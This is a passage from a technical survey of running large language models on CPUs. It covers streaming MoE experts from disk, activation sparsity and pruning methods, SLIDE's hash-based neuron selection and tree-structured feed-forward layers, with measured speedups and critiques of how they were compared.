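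Poperszky reports that six of eight claims about the design hold. Several of the six follow from the file format, such as the claim that the program reads only the chosen experts. Measurements refuted the claim that telling the processor to load weights into its cache early would help. In the 30.9-billion-parameter model, the thread that did this took up about 48% of decoding time, and switching it off raised the speed from 2.58 to 4.96 tokens per second. The evidence for a faster arrangement of the weights on disk was inconclusive, because the drive's own cache could explain the difference.

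Poperszky calculated that, in a small model, the delays halve the data on the critical path (the reads that hold up the next step), from 9.0 to 4.5 MB per token. The processor still has to read the other 4.5 MB, so this helps only if those weights can arrive from a slower source while the processor is busy.

Koutsiaris instead made Daedalus-150M a small dense model with few attention layers. With 2,048 tokens of context, it decoded at 739 tokens per second on eight threads, 1.76 times as fast as the matched all-attention model. With an empty context, it was 1.20 times as fast. Koutsiaris rejected an MoE design because there was no precedent for one below a billion parameters, and because the MoE code in llama.cpp assumes one vendor's way of scoring experts.

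Daedalus averaged 47.3 on five multiple-choice benchmarks, against 42.2 for GPT-2, a model of similar size from 2019. Another model with 135 million parameters, trained on over 30 times as much text, scored 51.2. Converting Daedalus's weights to 4 bits raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 6%. Nearly half of its convolution channels do nothing, but llama.cpp rejects the model file if some of them are removed. The whole model and its cache fit in 128 MB, so it is weak evidence about how to run models hundreds of times larger.

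### Reading experts from disk

When an MoE model is too big for main memory, a program can leave the experts on a solid-state drive and read only those that the router picks. One such program, colibrì, can run the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on a computer with 25 GB of memory. According to its developer's *Show HN* post on Hacker News, the 17 billion parameters needed for every token stay in memory and take up about 10 GB at 4 bits. The experts take up about 370 GB on the drive, and colibrì keeps recently used ones in spare memory.

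For each token, the newer GLM-5.3 uses 8 of 256 experts in each of 75 layers, and each expert takes up 21.2 MB, according to *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*. That comes to 12.7 GB of experts per token. A drive that reads 3.5 GB/s, like the one in Poperszky's cloud server, would take 3.6 seconds to read them if none were already in memory. Ordinary desktop memory at 50 GB/s would take a quarter of a second.

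Poperszky measured how long disk reads take by moving the experts of the 30.9-billion-parameter model to that drive. If computing a token takes time C and reading the disk takes time D, doing one after the other takes C + D. The delay built into the model lets the two overlap, so the time per token can fall towards the larger of C and D.

With 32 threads, computing (C) took about 173 milliseconds per token and reading from the drive (D) about 517. Overlapping them cut the measured time from 689 to 641 milliseconds, a gain of 7%. The 68% gain that Poperszky highlights came with only four threads, when computing was slow enough to take about as long as reading. In both cases the model ran at about 1.5 tokens per second, roughly a quarter of its speed with all the weights in memory. Four simultaneous reads were no faster than one, because one already used the drive's full bandwidth. On a desktop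 with a slower drive, reading took 3.4 seconds per token and overlapping brought no consistent gain.

Kimi K3 is an extreme case. *Waste engine* describes another streaming program that runs all 1.42 TB of it on a laptop. Based on the dimensions Moonshot AI gives, the 16 experts that a token uses in each of 92 layers total about 24 GB at 4 bits. The parameters that every token needs take up another 28 GB, more than many laptops can keep in memory. If the laptop has to read both from disk, each token takes about 15 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, and more than 30 seconds on a drive slower than 1.7 GB/s. At 15 seconds per token, a 500-token answer takes about two hours.

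### Overnight batches, long prompts and agents

Slow generation matters little when nobody is waiting. At 2.36 tokens per second, a desktop could write up to 68,000 tokens in eight hours, less the time spent reading prompts. Yune and colleagues call this "overnight-batch" speed and suggest using it to summarise patients' records, which would not have to leave the clinic. They tested with synthetic records and did not assess the medical quality of the answers. Findley suggests keeping a local model for slow batch jobs and as a fallback when paid services are down.

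A newer server can process many requests at once. AMD (2026) tested its ZenDNN library in llama.cpp on one 128-core EPYC processor, with 128 simultaneous requests and 8-bit weights. Its figures imply that the server generated about 220 tokens per second in total with Mixtral-8x7B, an MoE model, and about 87 with Qwen3.6-27B, or about 1.7 and 0.7 tokens per second for each request. ZenDNN made prompt processing 4.5 times as fast for Mixtral, but it doesn't speed up the expert layers of models with more than 32 experts per layer, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3.

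Long prompts are a bigger problem than slow answers. Findley's server reads prompts at about 16 tokens per second, so a 32,000-token prompt would take over half an hour. Intel's engineers, using a far more expensive machine, processed a 1,024-token prompt with DeepSeek-R1 in 1.9 seconds. At that rate, 32,000 tokens would take about a minute.

*1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* reports a 44-minute wait for a prompt of about 16,000 tokens. The model, an earlier Kimi with about a trillion parameters, ran on a 16-core EPYC processor with 12 channels of fast memory. The article describes these runs as CPU-only, but the benchmark command it lists places attention on a GPU. The figures probably come from the CPU alone, because a separate run using both the CPU and a GPU processed prompts at least about ten times as fast.

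The Kimi model also slowed from about 10 tokens per second to 2.4 after the long prompt. The article attributes this to the attention cache, which is 4.1 GB. Reading that much would take only about 7 milliseconds at the memory's rated bandwidth, but the time per token grew by about 300 milliseconds, so most of the slowdown must come from something else, such as the attention arithmetic or inefficient software.

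Slow inference affects agents most because they call the model repeatedly, adding a tool's output each time. Saving the processed prompt helps, and the Kimi server could look up an earlier one in 62 milliseconds. But a changed timestamp near the start of the prompt forces the model to process everything after it again. Even when most of the saved prompt was reusable, 1,050 new tokens took about five and a half minutes to process, and a 1,024-token answer took another eight. At that pace, a task with 50 such steps would take more than 11 hours.

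## Skipping zeros: sparse activations and pruned weights

An MoE model saves work by skipping whole experts. A processor can also skip single neurons whose values are known to be zero, in a dense model or inside an expert. This finer sparsity saves much less than routing does, but it can work in any model with feed-forward layers, including models small enough for a desktop.

### Why a gated layer can save at most two-thirds

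In a gated feed-forward layer with D inputs and D outputs, W₁ computes a gate for each neuron, W₂ computes a value that is multiplied by that gate, and W₃ computes the output from the products. If a gate is zero, the processor can skip that neuron's D weights in W₂ and its D weights in W₃, but it still has to multiply the input by all of W₁ to find out which gates are zero.

Each matrix has DF weights, so a dense layer does 3DF multiplications per token. If a share s of the gates is zero, the layer needs only DF + 2(1 − s)DF, which reduces the work by a factor of

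$$\frac{3}{3-2s}$$

At 90% sparsity this factor is 3/1.2, or 2.5. At 99% it is 2.9, and it would reach 3 only if every gate were zero. When the processor handles one token at a time, it uses each weight once, so the bytes it reads fall by the same factor.

The whole model speeds up less than its feed-forward layers because attention doesn't get the same reduction in work. If the feed-forward layers hold three-quarters of a model's weights, cutting their work by a factor of 2.5 leaves 55% of the total, which makes the whole model at most 1.8 times as fast. Even with every gate at zero, it would be at most twice as fast.

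Most current models have no exact zeros because their designers replaced the rectifier with smoother functions that give slightly better quality. The most common one, SiLU, is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns negative inputs into small negative numbers. Software can round the smallest values in a finished model to zero, but this soon harms the model. *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters loses 1% of its quality before it reaches 40% sparsity. At 40%, the savings formula gives a factor of only 1.4.

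### Training a model to have more zeros

Lomeli and colleagues, mostly at Meta, instead change the model partway through training, which they call model casting. They first train a SiLU model on 80 tokens per parameter. Then they replace SiLU with a function that is identical for positive inputs and exactly zero for negative ones, train on another 80 tokens per parameter, and finish with 20 more while lowering the learning rate.

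The new function alone gave 69% sparsity in a model with 0.81 billion parameters. To increase sparsity further, the training objective includes a penalty that grows with the size of the gate values. The penalty's strength changes by about 3% at every step, rising if the measured sparsity is below the target and falling if it is above. The developer can therefore choose the sparsity, which earlier methods mostly did not control.

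With a sparsity target of 90%, the model reached 89%, and its feed-forward layers needed 2.48 times fewer operations. Its prediction loss was 0.68% higher than that of a dense model with the same amount of training. Switching to a plain rectifier without the penalty raised the loss by almost as much, 0.65%, but gave only 76% sparsity. Lomeli and colleagues also tested two methods that need no retraining. At the same loss as a cast model with 75% sparsity, those methods reduced operations by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.0 for the cast model.

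They also ran twelve standard benchmarks, because a small rise in loss doesn't show what the model can still do. The average score fell by 0.4 points at the 90% target. Casting lowered scores more when they started from Qwen3-1.7B, a finished model from Alibaba. The average fell by 1.6 points compared with a version that had the same extra training but kept SiLU, and the two code-generation scores fell by about 4 points each. The extra training alone had lowered the average by 2.5 points.

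Casting also works inside experts, but it raises the loss more. In a small MoE model that uses two of eight experts per token, reaching 89% sparsity raised the loss by 4.2%. Stopping at 59% raised it by 1.7% and gave a saving of about 1.6 times in the experts. These experiments don't show how experts in a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would respond, though Lomeli and colleagues found that larger dense models are easier to make sparse.

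### A cheaper gate

Since W₁ sets the limit of 3, Lomeli and colleagues also designed a layer with a smaller gate, which they call LoPA gating. They replace W₁ with the product of two thin matrices of rank r, plus a fixed matrix that simply copies one input value to each neuron. Without the fixed matrix the model was noticeably worse. They then widen the layer from F to F′ neurons so that the total number of parameters stays the same. The saving becomes

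$$\frac{r(D+F')+2DF'}{r(D+F')+2(1-s)DF'}$$

Their largest model has 5.8 billion parameters, with D = 3,840 and r = 480, and F grows from 10,240 to about 14,200. The gate now needs 8.7 million multiplications instead of 39 million. At 90% sparsity the other two matrices need 10.9 million, so the layer does 19.6 million instead of 118 million, about a sixth as many. The maximum saving, at full sparsity, rises from 3 times to about 13.5 times.

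The loss was 0.65% higher than the dense model's at this size and 0.93% higher at 0.81 billion parameters. But the developer has to choose the design before training starts. Converting the existing 0.81-billion-parameter model to a thin gate removed about a fifth of its parameters and raised the loss by 2.2%.

### What the measured speedups refer to

Lomeli and colleagues timed the 5.8-billion-parameter model generating one token at a time on a CPU and on a GPU. The table gives the speedups at 90% sparsity relative to the dense model.

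| Gate | Fewer operations in the feed-forward layers | CPU, whole model, 32-bit | GPU, feed-forward layers only, 32-bit | GPU, feed-forward layers only, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5× | 1.53× | 2.06× | 1.71× |
| LoPA | 6.0× | 1.88× | 3.31× | 2.41× |

The CPU figures include attention and everything else the model does, while the GPU figures leave these out, so the table doesn't show that sparsity helps the GPU more.

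If the feed-forward layers take about 77% of the GPU's time, matching their share of this model's weights, the GPU's speedups for the whole model would be roughly 1.7 and 2.2 at 32 bits, and 1.5 and 1.8 at 16 bits. The real figures are probably lower because, as Lomeli and colleagues found, other overheads such as managing the attention cache and running Python code take up more of the time on the GPU. Across the whole model, the gains on the two chips are therefore about the same.

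Sparsity can add to the speedup from quantization. On an H100, storing the weights in 8 bits made the dense feed-forward layers 2.8 times as fast as at 32 bits, and adding LoPA gating at 90% sparsity raised this to 8.1 times. At 4 bits the figures were 3.4 and 8.5. Sparsity therefore made the quantized layers 2.5 to 2.9 times as fast, but going from 8 to 4 bits barely sped up the sparse layers.

### Spark Transformer

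*Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the gate in another way, by computing it from only part of the input. The group, at Google, trained a version of the company's Gemma-2 2B in which each token is a list of 2,304 numbers and each layer has 13,824 neurons. The first 1,024 numbers produce a score for every neuron, and the model keeps the roughly 8% of neurons with the highest scores. Only these neurons read the other 1,280 numbers and write to the output. For one token the processor reads about 18 million weights per layer instead of 64 million, or 3.5 times fewer. Unlike Davis and Arel's predictor, the scores can't miss a neuron that matters, because they are part of the layer's definition and the model is trained with them from the start.

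Picking the top 8% normally means sorting the scores. A standard routine for this made training more than ten times slower on Google's accelerators. Chong You and colleagues instead assume the scores roughly follow a bell curve and calculate a cutoff from their mean and standard deviation. For 8%, the cutoff is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The share of active neurons stayed close to 8% throughout training.

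They applied the same idea to attention, so each token attends to at most 256 earlier tokens. Together the two changes cut the operations per token by a factor of 2.5, and the model scored about as well as the ordinary Gemma-2 2B on standard benchmarks.

On a 16-core CPU, the sparse model decoded 1.35 to 1.79 times as fast as the ordinary one, depending on the length of the prompt. On an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU, it was 1.25 to 1.40 times as fast. These speedups are easier to compare than Meta's because both are for the whole model, but You and colleagues used different programs on the two chips.

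On a four-core CPU with a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the time per token fell from 141 to 86 milliseconds in decode and from 28 to 15 in prefill. Prefill gets faster because each token needs arithmetic for only 8% of the neurons, and arithmetic speed limits a small CPU during prefill. The CPU may still have to read nearly all the weights, because the program processes the prompt in pieces of 64 tokens. If each token chose its 8% independently, the 64 tokens together would need 99.5% of the neurons.

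### Better software for GPUs

GPUs have been bad at this kind of sparsity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official GPU routines for sparse matrices can run slower than the dense ones, even though they do far less arithmetic.

Part of the problem for GPUs is finding the zeros. A GPU multiplies dense matrices by dividing the result into rectangular tiles, which separate groups of threads compute. The usual sparse format packs each row's non-zero values together at the start of the row, along with their positions. No group of threads computes a whole row, so to pack the rows the GPU has to synchronise the groups or run another program over the finished result. Either can use up the time saved by skipping zeros.

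Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI in Tokyo and at Nvidia, instead pack the values within each tile, so the threads that compute the gate can write it out directly in packed form. For each non-zero gate, a second program computes the neuron's value from W₂, multiplies it by the gate, and adds the neuron's row of W₃, scaled by the product, to the output. It never has to store the values from W₂ in the GPU's main memory.

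The models were trained with the rectifier and a penalty similar to Meta's. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, the penalty cut the average number of active neurons from 911 to fewer than 30, or about 0.5%. The model averaged 46.2% on seven tasks, compared with 46.4% without the penalty. On H100 GPUs, the sparse models processed text 17% to 20.5% faster than dense ones and used 12% to 17% less energy per token, with the largest gains in the 2-billion-parameter model. Stronger penalties raised the speedup to as much as 30% but reduced accuracy somewhat. The software also made training up to 21.9% faster.

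A gain of 20% is small for a model in which 99.5% of the gates are zero. By the formula, its feed-forward layers need just over a third as many operations, and if they did two-thirds of the work, the whole model should run about 1.8 times as fast. But Cetin and colleagues processed many tokens at once, which lets a GPU use its tensor cores, units that multiply small dense blocks. They note that tensor cores can do up to orders of magnitude more operations per second than the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. The ordinary units have to process the scattered non-zero values, so skipping zeros saved only operations that the tensor cores would have done quickly.

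GPUs do better with a single request. *SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small predictor to pick the neurons before the gate runs. This made text generation up to 1.8 times as fast on an RTX 3090 with three 7-billion-parameter models that have about 90% sparsity.

### Whether sparsity still favours CPUs

When serving one user, sparsity no longer clearly helps CPUs more than GPUs. Both spend most of decode loading weights from memory, so reading fewer weights speeds up both. The RTX 3090's speedup of up to 1.8 times is about as large as the best CPU results from Meta and Google. In Google's test, the CPU gained more than the T4, but the difference was modest and could partly come from the software.

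CPUs do seem to gain more from sparsity when they process many tokens at once. The gain was 1.86 times for Google's four-core prefill and 1.2 times for the H100, although Google's figure also includes savings in attention. This makes sense if the CPU runs its dense arithmetic on ordinary vector instructions, because switching to sparse code then gives up no special hardware. A Xeon with AMX would probably have the same problem as the GPU, since AMX also needs full blocks of numbers. An extra factor of about 1.5 would still leave the GPU far ahead in arithmetic.

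CPU advocates prefer to compare a sparse model on a CPU with a dense one on a GPU. With LoPA gating at 90% sparsity, Meta's 5.8-billion-parameter model reads about 2.8 times fewer bytes per token than a dense model of the same size. The H100 has 7.6 times the memory bandwidth of the two-Xeon server discussed earlier, so the dense model on the GPU would still be faster. MoE routing saves far more, about 18-fold in DeepSeek-V3. Activation sparsity is therefore more useful as an addition to MoE than as a replacement, if developers can reduce the loss Meta measured inside experts.

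### Neural Magic and pruned networks

Pruning avoids the limit of 3 because the zeros are in the weights, and their positions are fixed before the model runs. The software can pack all three matrices in advance and skip the zeros in each.

A pruned model has to store the positions of its nonzero weights as well as their values. A simple way is to use one extra bit per weight to mark whether it is zero. If a fraction s of the weights are zero and each remaining weight takes b bits, the model needs 1 + (1 − s)b bits per original weight. The table shows how much smaller this makes the model than a dense one at the same precision.

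| Bits per weight | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8× | 2.8× | 6.2× |
| 8 | 1.6× | 2.4× | 4.4× |
| 4 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.9× |

Pruning thus helps least when the weights are already stored in few bits. A developer who has quantized a model to 4 bits needs to prune 75% of the weights to halve its size again.

Neural Magic, which promised GPU-class speed from pruned networks on CPUs, grew out of research by Nir Shavit and Alexander Matveev at MIT, who were mapping the connections in brains. Its engine, DeepSparse, dealt with the memory problem by changing the order of computation. A network normally runs layer by layer, and a CPU has to write each layer's full output to main memory and read it back for the next. Neural Magic (2021) described cutting the network into vertical strips instead, called Tensor Columns. A core computes a small piece of the first layer,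 keeps the result in its cache, and uses it for the matching piece of the next layer. If the strip is narrow enough, the core hardly uses main memory.

Running a network in strips suits image networks because each part of a layer depends on only a small area of the previous layer, and the intermediate results are large compared with the weights. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, and after 90% of them are pruned, the rest can fit in a server CPU's cache. When a large language model generates one token, its intermediate results are a few thousand numbers and its weights are many gigabytes, so running it in strips would save little.

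The company's results show how much the comparison depended on the GPU. *Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference* (Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues, 2020) tested three image classifiers on a 24-core Intel processor, using sparse activations rather than pruned weights. About half of the activations were already zero, and a short round of retraining raised the share to between 60% and 67%, with an accuracy loss below 0.3%. Beyond a certain level of sparsity in each layer, further retraining could not recover the accuracy.

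Their code first picked out the non-zero values and their positions with AVX-512 instructions, then multiplied only those values. It ran the classifiers 1.75 to 1.86 times as fast as MXNet, then a widely used program. On wider and deeper networks, with up to 84% zeros, it was up to 2.57 times as fast as their own dense code.

Using sparsity, the CPU ran ResNet-50 on a batch of 64 images in 181 milliseconds, compared with 350 on a GPU. But the CPU was already faster with dense code, at 256 milliseconds, because it was a recent model and the GPU was an Nvidia K80 from 2014.

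### Pruning language models

Neural Magic had pruned more than 90% of the weights of BERT and similar small models, but larger language models tolerate much less pruning. Red Hat's *Sparse fine-tuning for accelerating LLMs with DeepSparse* (2023) describes how Neural Magic's engineers pruned MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, while training it further on about 7,000 school mathematics problems. They could remove 70% of the weights without losing accuracy, or 60% if they also stored the weights in 8 bits. The 8-bit version generated 26 tokens per second on eight CPU cores with 4 GB of memory, about 7 times as fast as the dense model.

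Most of that speedup probably came from quantization. The dense model stored its weights in 32 bits, so switching to 8 bits alone makes it four times smaller. By the formula above, pruning 60% shrinks the 8-bit model by another 1.9 times, to about 3.7 GB, which is close to the 4 GB that the engineers reported. The accuracy result is also limited to one task. The original model solved none of the problems, and the pruned one was judged against a dense model trained for that task.

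For a general model, the limit on pruning seems to be lower still. Neural Magic (2024) removed half of the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the 95% it had promised for BERT, and retrained the model on 13 billion tokens to recover accuracy. The pruned model averaged 62.2 on one set of benchmarks, compared with 63.2 for the original, and 53.9 on another, compared with 55.3.

That model's zeros follow a fixed pattern designed for GPUs, with two zeros in every group of four weights. PyTorch's developers describe this 2:4 pattern as a compromise because placing zeros freely preserves accuracy better, but Nvidia's and AMD's chips can speed up regular patterns. On Nvidia's H100 generation, the pattern alone raised throughput by an average of 20% and cut latency by 30%, according to Red Hat's *2:4 Sparse Llama FP8* (2024).

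CPUs can skip irregularly placed zeros, which still gave them an advantage in 2024. Sparsity alone made pruned Llama models run up to 3 times as fast as dense ones on CPUs with DeepSparse, and 1.7 times as fast on GPUs with Neural Magic's other engine. As with activation sparsity, these speedups are relative to a dense model on the same chip, and the dense model already ran much faster on the GPU.

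### What became of DeepSparse

Red Hat completed its purchase of Neural Magic in January 2025. The announcement emphasised the team's work on vLLM and model compression tools, and did not mention DeepSparse. On 2 June 2025 the team stopped developing DeepSparse and its companion pruning tools. According to its farewell notice, reproduced on Socket's *deepsparse* page, the team was shifting its focus to products built around vLLM. The notice doesn't mention any technical failure, but the team had lost its best argument for a CPU engine once customers moved from small networks that tolerate heavy pruning to large language models that don't.

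The team continued to prune models for GPUs. In June 2025, Red Hat's *Axolotl meets LLM Compressor* reported that Llama 3.1 8B with the 2:4 pattern and 4-bit weights was 5 times smaller than the original and up to 3 times as fast on an H100. The 4-bit quantization alone would have made it 4 times smaller.

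## Choosing a few neurons by hashing, trees or lookup

A gated layer that skips zeros still has to compute every gate. Other methods find the useful neurons without checking each one, so the computation needed to choose them grows more slowly than the layer's size, as Bengio originally hoped for conditional computation.

### Hash tables that find neurons

*SLIDE*, a 2019 paper by Chen, Medini and colleagues at Rice University and Intel, describes a program that trains networks with very wide layers on a CPU. They tested it on tasks with huge numbers of possible answers. In one, Amazon-670K, the network receives a product description and picks related products from a list of 670,091. It has a hidden layer of 128 neurons and an output neuron for every product, so the output layer has about 86 million weights. Only about 75 of the input numbers are non-zero for a typical product, so the hidden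 layer needs about 10,000 multiplications, and over 99% of the work is in the output layer.

An output neuron tends to produce a large value when its weights point in roughly the same direction as the 128 hidden values. SLIDE looks for such neurons with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar lists of numbers the same short code more often than dissimilar ones. One version multiplies a list by a random vector of +1s, 0s and −1s and keeps only the sign of the result. Nine random vectors give nine signs, or 512 possible codes. SLIDE builds a table with a bucket for each code and puts every neuron in the bucket for its weights' code. For each input, it computes the code for the hidden values and looks in the matching bucket.

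With one table, a single differing sign would hide a good neuron, so SLIDE keeps many tables with different random vectors. Suppose p is the chance that one random vector gives the input and a neuron's weights the same sign. If there are L tables and each uses K signs, the neuron turns up in at least one of the opened buckets with probability

$$1-(1-p^K)^L$$

For Delicious-200K, a set of web bookmarks with 205,443 possible labels, the group used K = 9 and L = 50. A neuron at right angles to the input, whose value would be zero, has p = 0.5 and is retrieved 9% of the time. A neuron at 54 degrees has p = 0.7 and is retrieved 87% of the time.

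Opening all 50 buckets would still return some 19,000 irrelevant neurons. The fastest of SLIDE's three sampling methods opens them in random order and stops once it has enough neurons, which makes the sample somewhat worse. If two-thirds of each random vector is zero, computing the 450 signs that make up the codes takes about 19,000 additions, compared with 26 million multiplications for the full output layer.

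SLIDE computes only the neurons it found, treats the rest as zero and updates only the weights it used. As the weights change, some neurons belong in different buckets. SLIDE first moves them after 50 training steps, then at increasingly long intervals.

Each training example runs in its own thread, and the threads update the shared weights without waiting for each other. Conflicts are rare because two examples that each use under 0.5% of the output neurons seldom change the same weights. With 32 threads, SLIDE kept the cores 85% busy, compared with 32% for TensorFlow, a standard framework that computed the whole network.

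Beidi Chen and colleagues ran SLIDE on a server with two 22-core Xeons and compared it with TensorFlow on an Nvidia V100 GPU. SLIDE reached the same accuracy 1.8 times as fast on Delicious-200K and 2.7 times as fast on Amazon-670K, where it took 2 hours instead of 5.5. Larger memory pages and vector instructions sped it up by about another 1.3 times, which gives the paper's headline figure of 3.5 times.

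On Amazon-670K, SLIDE used about 3,000 output neurons per example, or one in 223, but it was only about 8 times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPU, or 10 times after extra tuning. Overhead used up much of the theoretical saving, and the SLIDE group's measurements showed that waiting for memory was the largest source of inefficiency.

### Why scattered reads waste bandwidth

A CPU reads main memory in fixed blocks called cache lines, usually of 64 bytes, so a program that needs one 4-byte number must still fetch the other 60 bytes. An output neuron in SLIDE has 128 weights, or 512 bytes at 32 bits each. If they sit next to each other, the processor reads eight cache lines and uses every byte. If the program instead stores the first weight of every neuron together, then the second weight of every neuron, and so on, the 128 weights are in 128 different lines. The processor then reads 8,192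 bytes to use 512, and a server with 440 GB/s of bandwidth delivers only about 27 GB/s of useful data.

Waiting for memory also slows the program. A server takes roughly 100 nanoseconds to fetch a line from main memory. A core that waits for each line before requesting the next gets 0.64 GB/s, so all 36 cores of the Xeon Platinum 8452Y would together get about 23 GB/s, a tenth of the bandwidth measured on that chip. Ordinary programs avoid this wait because they read memory in order, and the processor fetches the next lines before the program needs them. The processor can't predict which line a hash table lookup will need next.

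In *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021) rearranged SLIDE's data in memory. The original program stored each training example in a separate piece of memory and scattered the neurons. The new version puts a whole batch of examples in one long list and places all the neurons of a layer side by side. With hundreds of threads running, a neuron's neighbour is often one that another thread is about to need, so it helps again when the processor loads nearby data in advance. Each core also runs two threads, so one can work while the other waits for memory.

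The group, which again included Intel engineers, also rewrote the arithmetic for AVX-512 and stored numbers in 16 bits where that helped. They tested on two servers, one with 48 cores and a newer one with 112 cores in four processors. The table shows training speed relative to TensorFlow on a V100, so 1 means as fast as the GPU.

| Dataset | TensorFlow, 112 cores | Original SLIDE, 48 cores | Original SLIDE, 112 cores | New SLIDE, 48 cores | New SLIDE, 112 cores |
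|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-670K | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| WikiLSHTC-325K | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.44 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Text8 | 0.89 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 15.5 |

The paper reports a speedup of "up to 7x" for the new program over the original on the same 112-core server. Daghaghi and colleagues estimate that vector instructions and 16-bit numbers together account for a factor of about 1.7. For Amazon-670K, that leaves a factor of about 4 for the changes to memory layout, which did not alter the algorithm.

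### What SLIDE does and doesn't show about GPUs

SLIDE is good evidence that a sparse method on a CPU can beat a dense one on a GPU. It is much weaker evidence about how the two chips compare, because the GPU computed every output neuron and the CPU computed fewer than one in 200. Daghaghi and colleagues did not investigate whether the hashing method would also work on a GPU, and describe their V100 results as "out-of-box".

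In the 2019 tests, the GPU's one shortcut was to compute only a random sample of the outputs. It needed about 20% of them to reach decent accuracy and still ended up less accurate than SLIDE. Choosing neurons to suit the input therefore matters, but that advantage comes from the algorithm rather than the CPU.

The table also shows that these tasks suited the GPU poorly. Without any sparsity, TensorFlow on the 112-core server nearly matched the V100 on Amazon-670K. GPUs are normally much faster at dense arithmetic in large batches, and Beidi Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sparse inputs reduce the GPU's advantage.

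The original speedup also depended on the batch size. In 2019, the group trained on at most 256 examples at a time. Daghaghi and colleagues used batches of 1,024 because they found that this raised the precision on Amazon-670K from around 32% to more than 35%. At that size, the original SLIDE on 48 cores was slower than the V100, and on 112 cores it was only 10% faster.

Some of the criticism concerns the choice of hardware. The first paper's 2019 comparison used the V100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU. By 2021 the A100 had replaced it, and the CPU side of the comparison had grown to four processors. Neither paper compares the cost of the machines.

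The biggest limit of SLIDE's results is the type of network tested. SLIDE could in principle hash every layer, but the tests hashed only the output layer, which did nearly all the computation. A transformer's computation is spread over dozens of layers. In the earlier 16-billion-parameter example, an output layer for 128,000 tokens would have 524 million weights, about 3% of the total. Skipping all of that layer's computation would hardly change the model's speed. SLIDE's gains would carry over to a language model only if hashing could also find the right neurons in the hidden layers without hurting quality.

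Anshumali Shrivastava, who led the research at Rice, founded ThirdAI in April 2021 to sell this approach. Tharun Medini, who co-wrote the SLIDE paper with him, became its chief technology officer. According to InnovationMap's *money moves*, the company raised $6 million in seed funding to move AI training to cheaper CPUs. It later offered tools that run on CPUs, including an app called PocketLLM (InnovationMap, *How this Houston innovator is making AI accessible, personal, and safe*). A different company called ThirdAI, which other founders started in 2024 to diagnose faults in semiconductor plants, raised $3 million in February 2026 (Entrepreneur India, *Deeptech Startup ThirdAI Bags USD 3 Mn to Expand Operations*, 2026).

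Hashing has had little influence on how people run large language models. Popular programs for CPUs, such as llama.cpp and KTransformers, skip whole experts but don't use hash tables to choose neurons.

### Neurons arranged in a tree

A tree needs no separate hash tables because each neuron's output determines which neuron comes next. *Fast Feedforward Networks* (2023), by Peter Belcak and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zürich, used a few neurons as branching points that led to blocks of ordinary neurons. It reported that these networks ran up to 220 times as fast as dense feed-forward layers and up to 6 times as fast as mixture-of-experts layers.

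*Exponentially Faster Language Modeling* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2023) simplified the design and applied it to BERT, a small language model whose feed-forward layers have no gates. Each neuron in these layers multiplies the input by its input weights, passes the result through a smooth function called GELU, and adds its output weights, scaled by that value, to the layer's output. In the new version, each neuron's result also determines which neuron to compute next.

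In a tree of seven neurons arranged in three levels, neuron 0 is at the top, and each neuron n in the first two levels has neurons 2n + 1 and 2n + 2 below it. If neuron n's result is positive, the processor goes to neuron 2n + 2. Otherwise, it goes to neuron 2n + 1.

- Neuron 0 has input weights (1, −1). The result is 1 − 2 = −1, so the next neuron is 1.
- Neuron 1 has input weights (2, 1). The result is 2 + 2 = 4, so the next neuron is 4.
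- Neuron 4 has input weights (−1, 1). The result is −1 + 2 = 1, and the path ends.

GELU turns the three results into −0.16, 4.00 and 0.84. If the output weights of the three neurons are (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2), the layer's output is

$$-0.16\,(1,0)+4.00\,(0.5,1)+0.84\,(0,2)=(1.84,\;5.68)$$

The processor never reads neurons 2, 3, 5 and 6. Doubling the size of the tree adds one step. A 12-level tree has 4,095 neurons and uses 12, or 0.3% (the paper twice misprints this as 0.03%), which cuts the layer's arithmetic by a factor of 341.

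A program normally slows down when it has to choose between branches, because the processor predicts the choice and loses time when the prediction is wrong. Belcak and Wattenhofer point out that the tree avoids this, because each comparison changes only the address of the next neuron's weights and not the instructions. The processor still can't fetch those weights until it knows the address, so one token has to wait for memory up to 12 times per layer. Twelve waits of 100 nanoseconds add about a microsecond. Each neuron's input weights fill about 3 KB at 32 bits, so the reads waste little bandwidth.

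The group trained models ranging from an ordinary dense layer, through many shallow trees, to one deep tree. The table gives their scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. It lists CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, separately because the trees had the most trouble with it.

| Feed-forward layer | Share of neurons used | Average of seven tasks | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
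| Dense, 3,072 neurons | 100% | 83.8 | 48.4 |
| 64 trees of 6 levels | 9.5% | 83.3 | 46.1 |
| 16 trees of 8 levels | 3.1% | 82.1 | 41.5 |
| One tree of 12 levels | 0.3% | 82.3 | 37.1 |
| One tree of 12 levels, trained twice as long | 0.3% | 83.0 | 35.1 |

The original BERT-base scored 83.0 and 51.3. The single deep tree matched BERT-base except on CoLA, but it needed twice the training time of the other versions. Using about a tenth of the neurons barely lowered the score on any task. The group trained most configurations only once, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

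### What the 78-fold speedup covers

The deep tree, which Belcak and Wattenhofer called UltraFastBERT, ran the feed-forward layer 78 times as fast as the best dense code on an Intel laptop processor. They didn't change attention, reasoning that a token attending to 128 others takes little more computation than 128 neurons would.

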